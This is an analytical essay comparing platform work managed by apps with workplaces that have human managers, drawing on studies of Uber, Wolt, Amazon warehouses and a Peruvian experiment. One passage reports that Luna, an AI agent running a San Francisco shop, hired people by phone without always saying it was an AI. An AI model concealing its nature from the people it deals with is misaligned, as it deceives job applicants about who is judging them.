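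Lyft has a similar assistant, which can look up a driver's recent rides and payments. Lyft (2025) reports that the assistant cut the average time to resolve a request by 87 per cent, that more than half of requests take under three minutes, and that drivers' use of it grew by 70 per cent in 2025. The company takes this growth as proof that people choose AI when they have a choice. It could also mean that the assistant became easier to find or that a person became harder to reach.

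An average can fall this far without helping the workers with the hardest problems. Suppose every request used to take 40 minutes, and a chatbot now settles 90 out of 100 in one minute each while the other ten still take 40. The average drops by 88 per cent, to 4.9 minutes, but ten workers wait as long as before. Lyft says its assistant sends people to a human specialist when they need more help. Workers with hard problems therefore depend on how quickly it does so and on what the specialist has the power to change.

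Companies may be tempted to keep fewer specialists. In July 2026 Uber laid off 10 per cent of its customer service team in favour of AI (Moon, 2026, *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*). *Gig Workers Turn to ChatGPT to Fight Uber and Instacart Account Deactivations* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that some workers use ChatGPT to organise evidence and write appeals, and that experts warn of invented or mistaken legal arguments. Uber and Instacart say that humans review the appeals. A chatbot may be most useful to workers who have a good case but write poorly in the company's language.

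### A gentler platform

Being managed through an app does not always feel harsh. For *Working with Wolt* (Kusk and Bossen, 2022), Kusk spent six months as a Wolt courier and interviewed other couriers, who were positive about the work. Wolt did not enforce penalties or cut their pay, and its human support staff helped when the software fell short. Kusk and Bossen call this "lenient algorithmic management" and contrast it with accounts of Uber and the American grocery-delivery company Instacart.

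Couriers still had to learn how to make the job pay. The successful ones worked at peak hours to avoid wasting time, combined several orders in one trip, and asked support to deal with difficult customers or cancel delayed orders. Support helped them earn money, since a courier who can get a late order cancelled in a minute may be able to take another one instead of waiting in the restaurant. Wolt says couriers in its own surveys consistently value fast, real-time support, along with pleasant customers and the freedom to choose their hours.

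Accounts from other Wolt couriers are much less favourable. In *A cycle of struggles in Copenhagen*, published by the activist magazine Notes from Below, a courier describes earning 200 kroner in four hours on a Friday night, about £6 an hour before tax. Some restaurants did not start cooking until the courier was nearby. In Budapest, Szabó (2025) spent four months studying migrant couriers whom Wolt manages through intermediary fleet companies, and found that these companies controlled them more tightly. The accounts differ partly because they come from different places and times. The differences also suggest that much of what workers attribute to the algorithm depends on company policy, such as whether there are penalties and how many people answer the chat.

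### What free hours are worth

Workers on many platforms say that being free to choose their hours is a main advantage, and economists have tried to estimate its monetary value. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) used hourly records of about 197,000 American Uber drivers from September 2015 to April 2016. They assumed that drivers work in a given hour only if they expect to earn at least their reservation wage, the minimum they would accept for that hour. This minimum changes all the time, for example when a child falls ill or an unexpected bill arrives.

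A driver's gain from an hour's work is the difference between the pay and that minimum. If $w$ is the expected pay and $r$ the reservation wage, the expected gain is

$$\Pr(r<w)\times\big(w-E[r \mid r<w]\big)$$

or the probability that the driver works, times the average gain when she does.

Suppose a driver can earn $20 an hour between six and ten in the evening. She would work three of those hours for as little as $10 each, but wants at least $35 for the hour when she puts her child to bed. If she can choose her hours, she works three and earns $60 for time she values at $30, a gain of $30. If she must take all four hours or none, she earns $80 for time she values at $65, so her gain falls to $15. If she wanted at least $60 for the bedtime hour, she would refuse the whole shift.

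Reservation wages can't be observed directly, so Chen and colleagues inferred them from behaviour. A driver who works when expected pay is $15 an hour but stays at home when it is $25 must have had something better to do the second time. They estimated the lowest pay each driver would usually accept at different times of the week and how much it varied unpredictably, then calculated the effects of stricter schedules at the same pay. The table gives the results for the median driver, who actually earned about $330 a week.

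| Schedule | Hours a week | Gain a week |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice every hour | 15.3 | $154 |
| Driver fixes hours at the start of the day | 7.1 | $49 |
| Driver fixes hours at the start of the week | 2.5 | $12 |
| Eight-hour shift or no work that day | 3.1 | $19 |
| Same weekly schedule for four weeks | 0 | $0 |

In the second row, drivers can still choose any hours they like, but they must decide in the morning. They lose about two-thirds of the gain, and the median driver would need 54 per cent more pay to make up for it. Most of the value therefore comes from being able to change plans at the last moment. Drivers who worked more than 37 hours a week also benefited from flexibility, and their gain under eight-hour shifts was only a quarter of their gain under free choice.

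These effects are large, but they apply to people who had already chosen this kind of work. Chen and colleagues mention an experiment in which applicants for call-centre jobs would, on average, give up little pay for flexible hours, although a minority valued flexibility highly. The imagined schedules are also stricter than those of many real jobs, where someone with a sick child can usually take the day off. One author worked for Uber, and another was a former employee with stock options. Uber could check how the paper presented confidential information but had no right to dispute the findings.

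The study estimates the value of choosing one's own hours, not of having an app as a manager. A company could let employees choose their hours and still give them someone to call. But Chen and colleagues recognise that this freedom, the main advantage of the work, can also allow so many drivers to work that hourly earnings fall very low.

Being able to choose their hours can make a job possible for online workers. Alexandra, a Romanian woman interviewed in the research behind the Berlin article, wanted to add to her husband's income without paying a babysitter, so she did small online tasks from eight or nine in the evening until midnight, after her baby had gone to sleep. A fixed shift would not have worked for her, but her flexible hours still meant working late after a day of childcare.

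The freedom to stop working is less useful to someone who needs to earn a certain sum by the end of the day. In January 2026 a Wolt courier in the Finnish city of Kuopio told PAM, a service workers' union, that he had to earn €100 a day to pay his bills. The day before, he had worked twelve hours to earn €116 before expenses and tax. Unpredictable pay makes such days harder to plan, as American workers told Human Rights Watch for *US Major Companies Violate Gig Workers Rights* (2025). Acceptance rates and bonuses also put pressure on logged-in workers to accept jobs.

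It is hard to say how many couriers are in this position, but they may be a minority on some platforms. *Working time patterns on digital platforms* (2025), from FAOS, a research centre at the University of Copenhagen, summarises a study of six years of Wolt's records. It divides couriers into "dabblers", who work briefly and sporadically, "temporaries", who work part time for a limited period, and "regulars", who work more or less full time for up to two years. Most couriers belong to the first two groups. But regulars each work far more hours, so they make up a larger share of deliveries than of couriers, and a survey that counts every courier equally will underrepresent the experience of full-time work.

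### Feeling in control

Cameron's research helps explain why people can enjoy work that software controls closely. She told Knowledge at Wharton that in a typical shift, a ride-hailing driver may complete only a dozen rides but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Many of these interactions involve a small choice, such as whether to accept a ride or move to a busier area. Some drivers follow every suggestion, hoping to benefit, while others try to outwit the system. Both groups feel they are making decisions and stay online, as the company wants.

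Cameron calls app-based work a "good bad job", meaning that people find it attractive despite serious problems in how it works. Most of the people she talks to enjoy it, or at least think it better than their alternatives, and some take pride in it. *Selling the self* (2025), a review of research on platform work by Cameron, Conzon and Lam, cites workers who spoke of regaining dignity and a sense of ownership, including one who said he had become his "own man". People who have had bad bosses may be relieved to deal with an app instead of someone who shouts at them.

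The review argues that platforms encourage this feeling because it benefits them. Lyft has used the advertising line "Maybe the best boss you've ever had is you." Platforms invite workers to see themselves as a product to improve, to express their personality at work, and to treat the work as a game. Workers may believe they are building skills when they have mainly learned how one company's surge pay works, and that knowledge is of little use elsewhere. The review also cites an American survey in which three in five platform workers had lost earnings because of technical problems with an app.

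If complaints are evidence of control and contentment is evidence of subtler control, it is hard to see what workers could say that would count against this argument. The study by Chen and colleagues partly tests it by looking at what drivers did rather than how they felt. The drivers made heavy use of their freedom to choose their hours, so their satisfaction with that freedom has a solid basis. The case that their freedom is an illusion is stronger for choices within a shift. Drivers can choose which rides to refuse, but the company decides what they see before choosing and the consequences of refusing.

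### Isolation, stress and accidents

Workers who have little contact with the firm may still have company from other workers. The Berlin courier met other riders in the streets and at restaurants, and Wolt couriers relied on local networks for help. In India, workers new to the apps, especially those with little experience of technology, learned the job from more experienced workers in their first weeks. This contact depends on the kind of work. Couriers waiting outside the same restaurant can talk to each other, but a driver alone in a car or a freelancer at home may have only an online group. Managers control some of the WhatsApp groups that Indian workers use and can remove someone who complains.

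Stress comes up often in interviews. *The bitter aftertaste of app-based food delivery*, a study of Just Eat, Foodora and Wolt in Denmark and Norway, draws on interviews with couriers, companies and unions. It describes the work as physically demanding and mentally exhausting. Cameron and colleagues cite many studies in which platform workers report anxiety and uncertainty. They also cite evidence that women and people of colour report more abuse from customers, more sexual harassment and more fear for their safety than white men do.

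None of this shows that algorithmic management causes the stress. People often turn to platforms after losing a job or falling into debt, so they may be anxious before they start. Couriers spend the day in traffic whoever manages them, and taxi drivers with a human dispatcher may meet the same abusive passengers. Comparing employed couriers with self-employed ones would help a little, but the two groups usually differ in pay and job security as well as in how closely software controls them.

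The best case for a causal link concerns time limits, because the mechanism is plausible. A driver has a reason to speed if the app counts them as late after five minutes, regardless of traffic. Interviewees in the Indian study made a similar complaint about warehouses, where targets did not change in extreme heat or heavy rain, and one company reportedly kept enforcing them in a flooded building. But interviews cannot establish how many accidents a deadline causes.

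A platform could measure how time limits affect safety by alternating longer and shorter limits hour by hour, as DiDi did with its dispatch systems, and comparing how often drivers brake hard. Accidents are rarer, so detecting a difference in them would take a much longer test.

Software can also make the work safer. Some Indian platforms log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue, and some apps have an emergency button or a helpline for women. A forced break protects passengers and other road users too, but it costs the driver income. A driver who needs the money can switch to a rival app unless the platforms share their records of hours worked.

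### Working around the app

Workers can depend less on any one app by using several. Gabriela, who moved to Berlin from Barcelona, rode for Deliveroo and later Lieferando, cleaned homes through Helpling, and occasionally sublet her flat on Airbnb. One person interviewed for the Indian study argued that this pressures platforms to pay well and clearly, because workers will leave those that don't. Using several apps helps less where companies cut pay at the same time, or where splitting the week between apps can mean missing a bonus for completing a set number of jobs. The Indian study's researchers also heard that platforms check workers' phones to see which other apps they use.

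Many individual tactics do the company no harm. In an ethnography of food couriers on two platforms, Bonifacio found that workers with different social and economic resources dealt with the apps differently, some reacting and others planning ahead. The planners were mostly making themselves more efficient, which the platforms to some extent expected and tolerated. Cini goes further, arguing that Deliveroo couriers can even help the company by breaking the rules. This could happen when a courier lends an account to a friend, which breaks the rules but gives the platform another person on the road.

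A collective refusal to work is much harder for a company to withstand. During fieldwork in Delhi, the Indian researchers saw couriers log off together at a quick-commerce company, which delivers groceries within minutes. The couriers said that the company had cut their pay while new recruits earned more for the same work. Some couriers whose pay had not changed joined them. The company raised its payments, and the strike ended.

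Workers find it hard to log off together because those who keep working benefit from a small strike. If ten couriers out of a hundred log off, the other ninety get more orders and may earn surge pay. Customers notice only when so many log off that orders go undelivered. The Delhi couriers probably found it easier to organize than ride-hailing drivers do, because quick-commerce couriers collect orders from small local warehouses and can talk while they wait. But they also took a risk, as one person told the researchers that platforms had deactivated workers for joining protests or raising concerns about their conditions.

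## How does this differ from a workplace where managers use algorithms?

The Delhi couriers had to strike before their company raised its payments. In a workplace that still has human managers, a worker who is unhappy about pay can usually start with a supervisor. The supervisor may have little power, but can at least explain what happened and pass the complaint on.

### Degrees of automation

In *Algorithmic Management*, Wood (2021) proposed a six-level scale for automating management, adapted from one that engineers use for self-driving cars. The scale divides a manager's work into directing, evaluating and disciplining people.

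| Level | What the software does | What human managers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Nothing | Everything |
| 2. Assistance | Advises on one of the three tasks | Decide, and can ignore the advice |
| 3. Partial | Carries out one of the three tasks | Carry out the rest |
| 4. Conditional | Carries out all three | Step in when the system needs them |
| 5. High | Carries out all three and deals with failures | Need not step in, but can overrule it |
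| 6. Full | The same as level 5 | Cannot overrule it |

In *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts*, Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2022) argue that even the most automated platforms fall short of the top of this scale, because they need people to design and maintain the software, handle unforeseen cases, and set the strategy and rules. They place platforms at a mixture of levels 3 and 4 and regard level 6 as science fiction.

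This is right about companies as a whole, but it proves less about individual decisions. A decision can be automated even if people designed the system that makes it, just as a self-driving car drives itself although engineers designed it. French and Dutch regulators found that Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud without any human involvement. Those suspensions were highly automated, even though people had written the rule. It is more useful to apply the scale to one decision at a time, because a single platform can be at level 5 for dispatch and level 2 for closing accounts.

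Baiocco and colleagues also argue, more convincingly, that workers often cannot tell whether a decision came from software or from a boss, so a manager can make an arbitrary decision and blame the system. A platform can also describe an automatic decision as human, which the Amsterdam appeal court suspected Uber of doing when it called the company's review of fraud cases symbolic.

### AI agents that hire and direct people

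In 2022 it was reasonable to say that software could not set workplace rules on its own. Andon Labs, a start-up that evaluates AI systems, has since tested this in real shops. It uses AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as email and a bank card.

In San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna got $100,000, internet access and an instruction to open a shop and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes, and did not always say it was an AI unless asked. It also wrote the staff's attendance policy.

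One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under Luna's policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days should have led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but lost track of the policy and took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

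People prompted the decision by Luna, an AI boss, to fire a worker, and then approved it. Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026) therefore overstates the AI's role by attributing the dismissal to it, as does Andon Labs in describing this as the first time an AI boss has fired a human employee. The company admits that it had to remind Luna to act. It also replayed the situation with other models, and The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the most advanced ones made the same decision while weaker ones were more hesitant.

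Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, run by an AI agent called Mona. When the café needed a barista, Mona posted the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without help, according to Fortune (2026). The baristas receive its instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona sometimes ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

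The café does not yet show that AI management is cheap. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. A busier shop could spread that cost over more customers.

These cases make part of Baiocco and colleagues' argument out of date. An agent has now written workplace rules and hired people under them. The hiring fits level 5 because the owners could overrule the agent but did not need to take part. People still chose the goal and corrected the agent when it forgot things. But Andon Labs had the dismissal reviewed voluntarily. The company formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that, in its words, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." Another company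 could use the same software without these safeguards, as far as local law allowed.

A marketplace called RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks such as deliveries. It claims more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), but that figure does not show how many people have found work. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 job posts visible on one day that month. About two-thirds had come through the ordinary web page and 99, or 32.7 per cent, through channels meant for software. A person could have been behind any of the 99, and an agent could have used the web page, so nobody can say how many of the employers were machines. Workers could not tell either, because the site labelled almost every post, including all 99, as coming from a human.

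### Who decides, and whom can the worker ask?

The next table compares typical arrangements in app-managed work and mixed workplaces. Individual firms vary, and so do the tools they use.

| Function | App-managed: who decides | App-managed: who can change it | Mixed: who decides | Mixed: who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Software and staff check documents, and most people who pass can start | Support staff, if a check goes wrong | A manager, sometimes from a shortlist that software has made | The manager or the personnel department |
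| Assigning | Dispatch software, in seconds | The worker can refuse, and support can sometimes cancel the job | A manager, or software whose rota the manager can correct | The manager, often on the spot |
| Monitoring | The app records location, speed and refusals | Engineers and policy staff, whom workers rarely meet | Scanners and computers keep records, and supervisors also watch | A supervisor who knows why a record is wrong |
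| Evaluating | Customers' ratings and automatic measures | Support staff, within narrow limits | A manager, often using scores | The manager or a more senior one |
| Paying | Software prices each job | Support can correct errors but not negotiate the formula | A contract or pay scale, with some room for managers | The manager, the payroll office or a union |
| Dismissing | Software flags or suspends, and staff may confirm | Staff who handle appeals, and in a few places an outside panel | A manager, sometimes because of a score | A senior manager, a union or a tribunal |
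| Hearing complaints | A chatbot first, then support staff | A specialist, if the case gets that far | The line manager | A senior manager or the personnel department |

Software records and scores workers in both settings. The clearest differences are who can change a decision and whether the worker knows that person. A line manager has usually seen the work and will have to deal with the worker again the next day, whereas a platform's support agent has a few messages and a case number and may never hear from the worker again.

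Having a manager can also be a disadvantage. A self-employed driver can refuse a job and accept the effect on future offers, whereas an employee who refuses a manager's instruction may face discipline. A manager who dislikes an employee can treat them worse in every respect listed in the table, and that same manager is the person best placed to hear the employee's complaint.

### Algorithms in ordinary firms

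The Joint Research Centre's EU-wide survey found that software that allocates working hours is far more common than strong algorithmic control. The centre's separate survey of Germany and Spain suggests that this is because many firms use software to schedule work but leave people to direct it. *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* reports that the most common practice was the automatic allocation of shifts or working time, which affected about 10 per cent of German workers and 20 per cent of Spanish ones. Only 4 per cent in Germany and 11 per cent in Spain followed automated instructions while they worked.

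Digital monitoring and algorithmic management were also more common among people who worked at home, in a vehicle or in public places, perhaps because firms use software mainly where a supervisor cannot see the work. An employed delivery driver or home carer may therefore have more in common with a platform courier than with an office colleague.

Software in ordinary workplaces often helps a person make a decision. Scheduling tools match shop workers to expected customer demand, and newsroom software shows editors how many people are reading each article. Call centres go further, with systems that correct agents' tone of voice during a call. The Joint Research Centre and the ILO found that algorithmic management was widespread in the logistics and healthcare workplaces they studied in Italy, France, South Africa and India. It simplified work and made it more efficient, but threatened job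 quality and made intrusive surveillance possible.

Baiocco and colleagues add that software in ordinary firms tends to move knowledge and control to the centre. A ward manager who used to plan the rota may now enforce one from head office, so the ward still has a human manager, but one with less to decide. Baiocco and colleagues expect the effects to depend heavily on how the firm already worked. This is plausible, because a strong union or an experienced supervisor can soften a bad system.

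Amazon's warehouses are the best-known case in which employees work under both a human manager and close algorithmic control. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied these warehouses for two years by following workers' online communities and interviewing 16 people. Handheld devices and barcodes on products and workers' badges record each person's work, which the company measures against a required rate.

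Recorded work does not always match the work people have done, and someone then has to sort out the difference. Suppose a warehouse worker spends ten minutes helping a colleague clear up a spill, and the scanner records ten minutes without a scan. A supervisor who saw the spill can correct the record, whereas a courier held up by a slow restaurant may have to argue with a chatbot. But the supervisor works within the same system, and warehouse managers use scores based on such records as grounds for sanctions and dismissal.

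Warehouse workers use what they call "tricks" to cope with the tracking. Cheon and Erickson compare these with the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy found in an aeronautics factory, where workers competed to beat their quotas. The games made dull work bearable and also raised the company's output. Ride-hailing drivers similarly try to outwit an app and stay online longer as a result. This pattern seems to depend more on having a measured target than on whether a supervisor is in the building.

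### What a manager's discretion adds

Discretion is a manager's freedom to depart from a rule or to decide where there is none. An experiment in Peru shows what can happen when an organisation removes it. Peru's environmental enforcement agency brings cases against companies that break environmental rules. A case lapses if the agency does not finish it within nine months of notifying the company, or twelve with an extension. Team leaders had always assigned cases to legal analysts, and often left some with much more work than others. In the first half of 2023 the agency developed an algorithm to share out the work more evenly and keep cases from lapsing. It also hired dozens of temporary analysts to help clear a large backlog in the second half of the year.

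The algorithm used each case's complexity to estimate how many days it would take, then chose and ordered cases so that analysts could finish as many as possible in the time they had. It also accounted for legal deadlines and evened out workloads. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested it on 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The algorithm first made a list for every analyst. The agency then deleted the lists of a randomly chosen group and asked managers to divide those cases among the group, so both methods started with similar cases.

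Analysts whose managers chose their cases had finished 44.1 per cent of them by the end of the year, compared with 37.8 per cent for analysts given the algorithm's lists. After adjusting for differences between the cases and the analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. Fines and appeals were about the same in both groups, so managers do not seem to have gained speed by lowering standards.

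The main reason appears to be that managers gave complex cases to analysts who could handle them. In the managers' group, an experienced analyst's case was about 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a less experienced colleague's. With the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points. The algorithm did roughly as well as managers on simple cases, and nearly all the loss came from complex ones.

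In an invented example, an expert needs two days for a simple case and five for a complex one, while a beginner needs three and twelve. There are two cases of each kind and ten days to finish them.

| | Expert | Beginner | Finished in ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple and one complex case each | 7 days | 15 days | 3 of 4 |
| Expert takes both complex cases | 10 days | 6 days | 4 of 4 |

Both analysts have two cases in either arrangement, so an algorithm that balances only the number of cases would not favor the second.

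The Peruvian estimate is imprecise. If the method of assignment made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7 per cent of the time. Plausible effects range from a fall of about ten points to almost no fall. Before the work began, the agency also dropped seven of the 46 lists in the managers' group, but only two of the 58 in the algorithm's group. If the dropped lists would have gone badly, the comparison makes the managers look better than they were. The managers also had fewer analysts to consider than usual, and may have taken more care over each.

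Even if the effect is real, it is evidence against this algorithm more than against automation in general. The agency had not yet hired 34 of the analysts when it ran the software, so nobody could have matched those lists to the people who would work on them. Ferreira and Cermeño León emphasise what managers knew from daily contact, such as who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure. But the mismatch they measured was in legal experience, which the agency had on file. An algorithm that used those files might have closed part of the gap.

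The experiment also tested a milder kind of automation by adding suggested completion dates to some cases, which analysts could ignore. These dates raised timely completion by about 4 points overall. The gain was about 5 points on managers' lists and close to zero on the algorithm's, though the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two differ. For an organisation with capable managers, such advice looks cheap to try before replacing them.

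### What discretion costs

Managers with discretion can give the good shifts to friends. A worker may find this hard to prove, because any single decision usually has a plausible explanation. A fixed rule at least treats two people with the same record alike, and an auditor can check it if the company hands it over. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite studies of government programmes in which limiting officials' discretion helped to curb favouritism. They also cite an experiment at an Alibaba warehouse in which workers thought software assigned tasks more fairly than a person did. However, they cite evidence in favour of discretion too, from research on tax audits in Senegal and environmental inspections in India.

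Managers' discretion can be unfair even when they use it well. The best analyst in a Peruvian team may have got the hardest cases month after month, for the same pay as a colleague with easy ones. This helps the agency meet its deadlines, but the analyst could reasonably complain that work and pay are unfairly distributed. The experiment found no sign that the algorithm did better in teams where managers had divided work most unevenly. Those teams finished more cases on time, perhaps because the fastest people had the most to do.

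Automation does not guarantee consistency. Dispatch software applies one formula to every driver, but an agent such as Luna makes judgements in words and may not retain its earlier decisions. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have dismissed the late employee much sooner. That leniency helped the employee but was unfair to any colleague who arrived on time. Perfectly consistent rules can also be unfair. Deliveroo's system in Bologna reduced riders' access to shifts whether they had missed work through illness or carelessness.

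Managers' discretion is probably most useful where tasks are few, long and varied, as in a legal department. Managers could add little by personally assigning Meituan's 60 million orders a day, but a small number of cases still need human judgement, such as when a courier is late because a road has flooded. A platform could automate nearly all its matching and still employ enough people to handle these cases, and Wolt's couriers seem to have benefited from such an arrangement.

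### Automation or self-employment?

Most platform workers have neither a manager nor an employment contract, so comparing an Uber driver with an office worker cannot show which absence causes a problem. The comparison is clearer with examples of workers who have both, only a manager, only a contract, or neither.

| | Employment contract | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly a human manager** | A legal analyst whose team leader assigns cases | A taxi driver who gets jobs from a human dispatcher |
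| **Mainly software** | A courier on an hourly wage whose jobs come from an app | An Uber driver |

The employed courier is the most useful case because this worker differs from a self-employed courier with the same app only in their contract. Suppose a delivery company has ten couriers, receives 20 orders an hour and pays £5 an order. Each courier earns £10 an hour. If ten more log in, each earns £5, and the company still pays £100 in total. If the couriers are instead employees on £12 an hour, doubling their number leaves each one's wage unchanged but raises the company's hourly bill from £120 to £240.

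The dispatch software could be identical in both cases, so low pay for standby time comes mainly from the contract, as does the company's lack of interest in limiting the number of couriers. The contract also affects what the company will want from its software, because a firm that pays for waiting has a reason to predict demand well and schedule no more people than it needs. Its couriers would then probably have fixed shifts and lose the freedom to log in when they like. The study of Uber drivers found that drivers value this freedom highly.

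Sick pay and protection against dismissal also come mainly from the contract. Andon Market's employee had software for a boss but still got warnings, training, guaranteed pay and a review by people before losing the job. A single dismissal at a company running a public experiment is weak evidence of what other employers would do, but it shows that a worker can have an automated manager without a platform driver's insecurity.

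Other problems remain when employment status stays the same. The analysts in Peru were doing the same job for the same agency, and changing who assigned their cases seems to have been enough to affect the results. Amazon's warehouse workers have contracts and supervisors but still work to a measured rate and deal with faulty records. Couriers with employment contracts would not learn from them why a closer job went to someone else.

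Better access to people can also help workers who stay self-employed. Drivers in Washington State did not become employees when they gained the right to a representative and an outside panel, but most of those who qualified for help got their accounts back. This suggests that a government can make deactivations easier to contest in at least two ways, by changing workers' status or by requiring the platform to let someone independent reconsider the decision.

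The two causes are also connected. Wood warns that algorithmic management may speed up the shift of work to contractors, agencies and platforms. A company that can direct and check people through a phone depends less on supervisors, so it can more easily use workers it does not employ. Some of what looks like an effect of self-employment may be an indirect effect of automation, because without the software the company might have had to hire those workers as employees. The influence could also run the other way. Cheon and Erickson cite research on Amazon which found that algorithmic monitoring was especially effective with people who were not used to stable employment and had few other options.

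## Which complaints about fairness dominate in each setting?

Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse workers are both closely measured, but their complaints seem to differ. Much of this apparent contrast comes from what researchers have chosen to ask. It is only partly true that platform workers complain most about pay, job allocation, missing explanations and closed accounts, while employees in mixed workplaces complain most about surveillance, pace, inaccurate evaluations, biased hiring or promotion, and managers who use the system to avoid responsibility.

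The table sorts these complaints by the kind of fairness at stake.

| Complaint | Where the guess expects it | Kind of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Pay is too low or the platform keeps too much | Platforms | Distributive |
| Good jobs go to other people | Platforms | Distributive, and procedural if the rule is inconsistent |
| Decisions come without reasons | Platforms | Informational |
| An account closes on weak evidence | Platforms | Procedural |
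| Surveillance is constant | Mixed workplaces | Interpersonal |
| The pace is too fast | Mixed workplaces | Distributive, because workers give more effort for the same pay |
| Scores are inaccurate | Mixed workplaces | Procedural |
| Hiring or promotion is biased | Mixed workplaces | Procedural, with distributive results |
| Managers blame the system | Mixed workplaces | Informational and interpersonal |

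Surveillance fits this scheme least well. It is mainly a matter of respect, because a driver may find a camera in the lorry cab degrading even if its records are accurate and the employer has fully explained its purpose.

### What drivers write about

The largest count of drivers' complaints comes from Reddit. *QuaLLM* (Nagaraj Rao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to analyze about 65,000 posts and 1.4 million comments, written between 2019 and 2022, from two forums for Uber and Lyft drivers. The model extracted 58,728 concerns about the platforms' algorithms and sorted them into four themes that the researchers had set.

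| Theme | Share of concerns | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 42% | How fares, surges and bonuses work |
| Predictability and control | 22% | Fluctuating pay, changes to the algorithm, poorly paid pick-ups and waits |
| Safety and time | 10.5% | Navigation, access to support, false complaints |
| Fairness and discrimination | 7% | The platform's share of fares, who gets rides, biased ratings, deactivation |
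| Other | 18.5% | Everything else |

Missing explanations seem to matter far more to drivers than fairness or pay, though most of what drivers want explained is money. *QuaLLM* also puts the platform's share of fares under fairness and fluctuating pay under predictability, so complaints about pay are spread over at least three themes.

*Rideshare Transparency* (2024) uses the same Reddit data and adds interviews with nine drivers. It regroups the concerns and counts 31,340 about transparency, up from 24,721. More than a third of these are about bonuses and surge pay. One driver wrote that passengers often reported paying $40 to $60 for a ride that earned the driver about $6. The researchers list this under confusion about surge pricing, but it is at least as much a complaint about distributive fairness.

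One way to separate the two is to ask whether a full explanation would end the complaint. A driver interviewed for the study described an Uber offer of $200 for 40 rides, which looked like a bonus but only topped up the pay of drivers who had earned less than $200 from those rides. Clearer wording would have prevented most of the disappointment. But the driver who got $6 might be angrier after seeing how Uber had divided the fare.

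Account closure is less prominent in these data than expected. It is one item in the smallest theme, although false passenger complaints, which can lead to closure, come under safety. Drivers may see surge prices several times a day, but most rarely or never lose an account, so a count of complaints will understate how much losing one hurts.

The counts are also rough. When two researchers checked 100 concerns, they agreed with the model's choice of theme for 74 per cent. In a separate sample, 45 per cent of the concerns the model had listed were not on the researchers' own list, mainly because they were not about algorithms. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues say that most of these were classed as "Other", but that category seems too small to hold them. If the sample was typical, at least 26 of those 45 percentage points must have stayed in the four themes. Transparency would probably still come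 first after a correction, but the two smallest themes could swap order.

Reddit users are not typical drivers either. *Rideshare Transparency* notes that they may be more opinionated, more comfortable with technology and more often male, and that English-language forums leave out many immigrant drivers. People also use these forums largely to complain, so the posts cannot show how many drivers are content.

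### How fair platform workers say the work is

A survey of Australian platform workers suggests less discontent. *Fairness Perceptions on Digital Labour Platforms* (Tran, 2023) analysed the answers of 888 people who had worked or offered services through a platform in the year to March 2019. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a statistical analysis grouped eleven of these into two scales.

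The first scale, autonomy, averaged 3.80. It covers whether workers can choose their tasks, hours, pace, methods and place of work, and be their own boss. The second, earnings, averaged 3.39. It covers whether income, fees and the rating system are fair, whether competition for work is reasonable, and whether workers get enough support in disputes. Both scores are above the midpoint of 3, so on average these workers judged neither side of the job unfair, though they were less positive about earnings.

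These averages can hide complaints about fairness. A worker could agree with "I can work the hours I choose" and still think the platform treats people badly, because the autonomy statements do not mention fairness. The earnings scale combines distributive and procedural fairness, so a worker who is happy with the pay but furious about the ratings would get a middling score. Tran also counted "I do not know" as a neutral 3, which pulls averages towards the middle. None of the statements was about receiving reasons for decisions, being treated with respect or losing an account.

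Tran found no difference between men and women or between younger and older workers. People who did both local and online platform work rated their earnings slightly higher, at 3.49, than those who did only local work (3.37) or only online work (3.33). Those who did both had a slightly lower autonomy score. Tran suggests that they have to work more to reach an income they consider fair. But the type of work accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in scores, so it predicts little about any one worker's scores.

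For *Fair Dealings with Algorithms?*, Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues (2024) surveyed 435 Uber drivers about how Uber matches them with passengers and evaluates their performance. Drivers who thought these decisions were fairer felt more supported by Uber and were more satisfied with the job, a relationship Tran did not examine. What made a decision seem fair depended partly on the type of decision and on whether drivers thought it called for mechanical or human skills.

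A companion paper, *Fairness in Algorithmic Management* (Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues, 2024), separates fair outcomes from fair processes and finds that outcomes were particularly important for whether workers felt supported by the company. That fits the frequent mentions of money in the Reddit posts. The finding also counters some scholars' doubts that people with such a loose tie to a company could feel supported by it at all.

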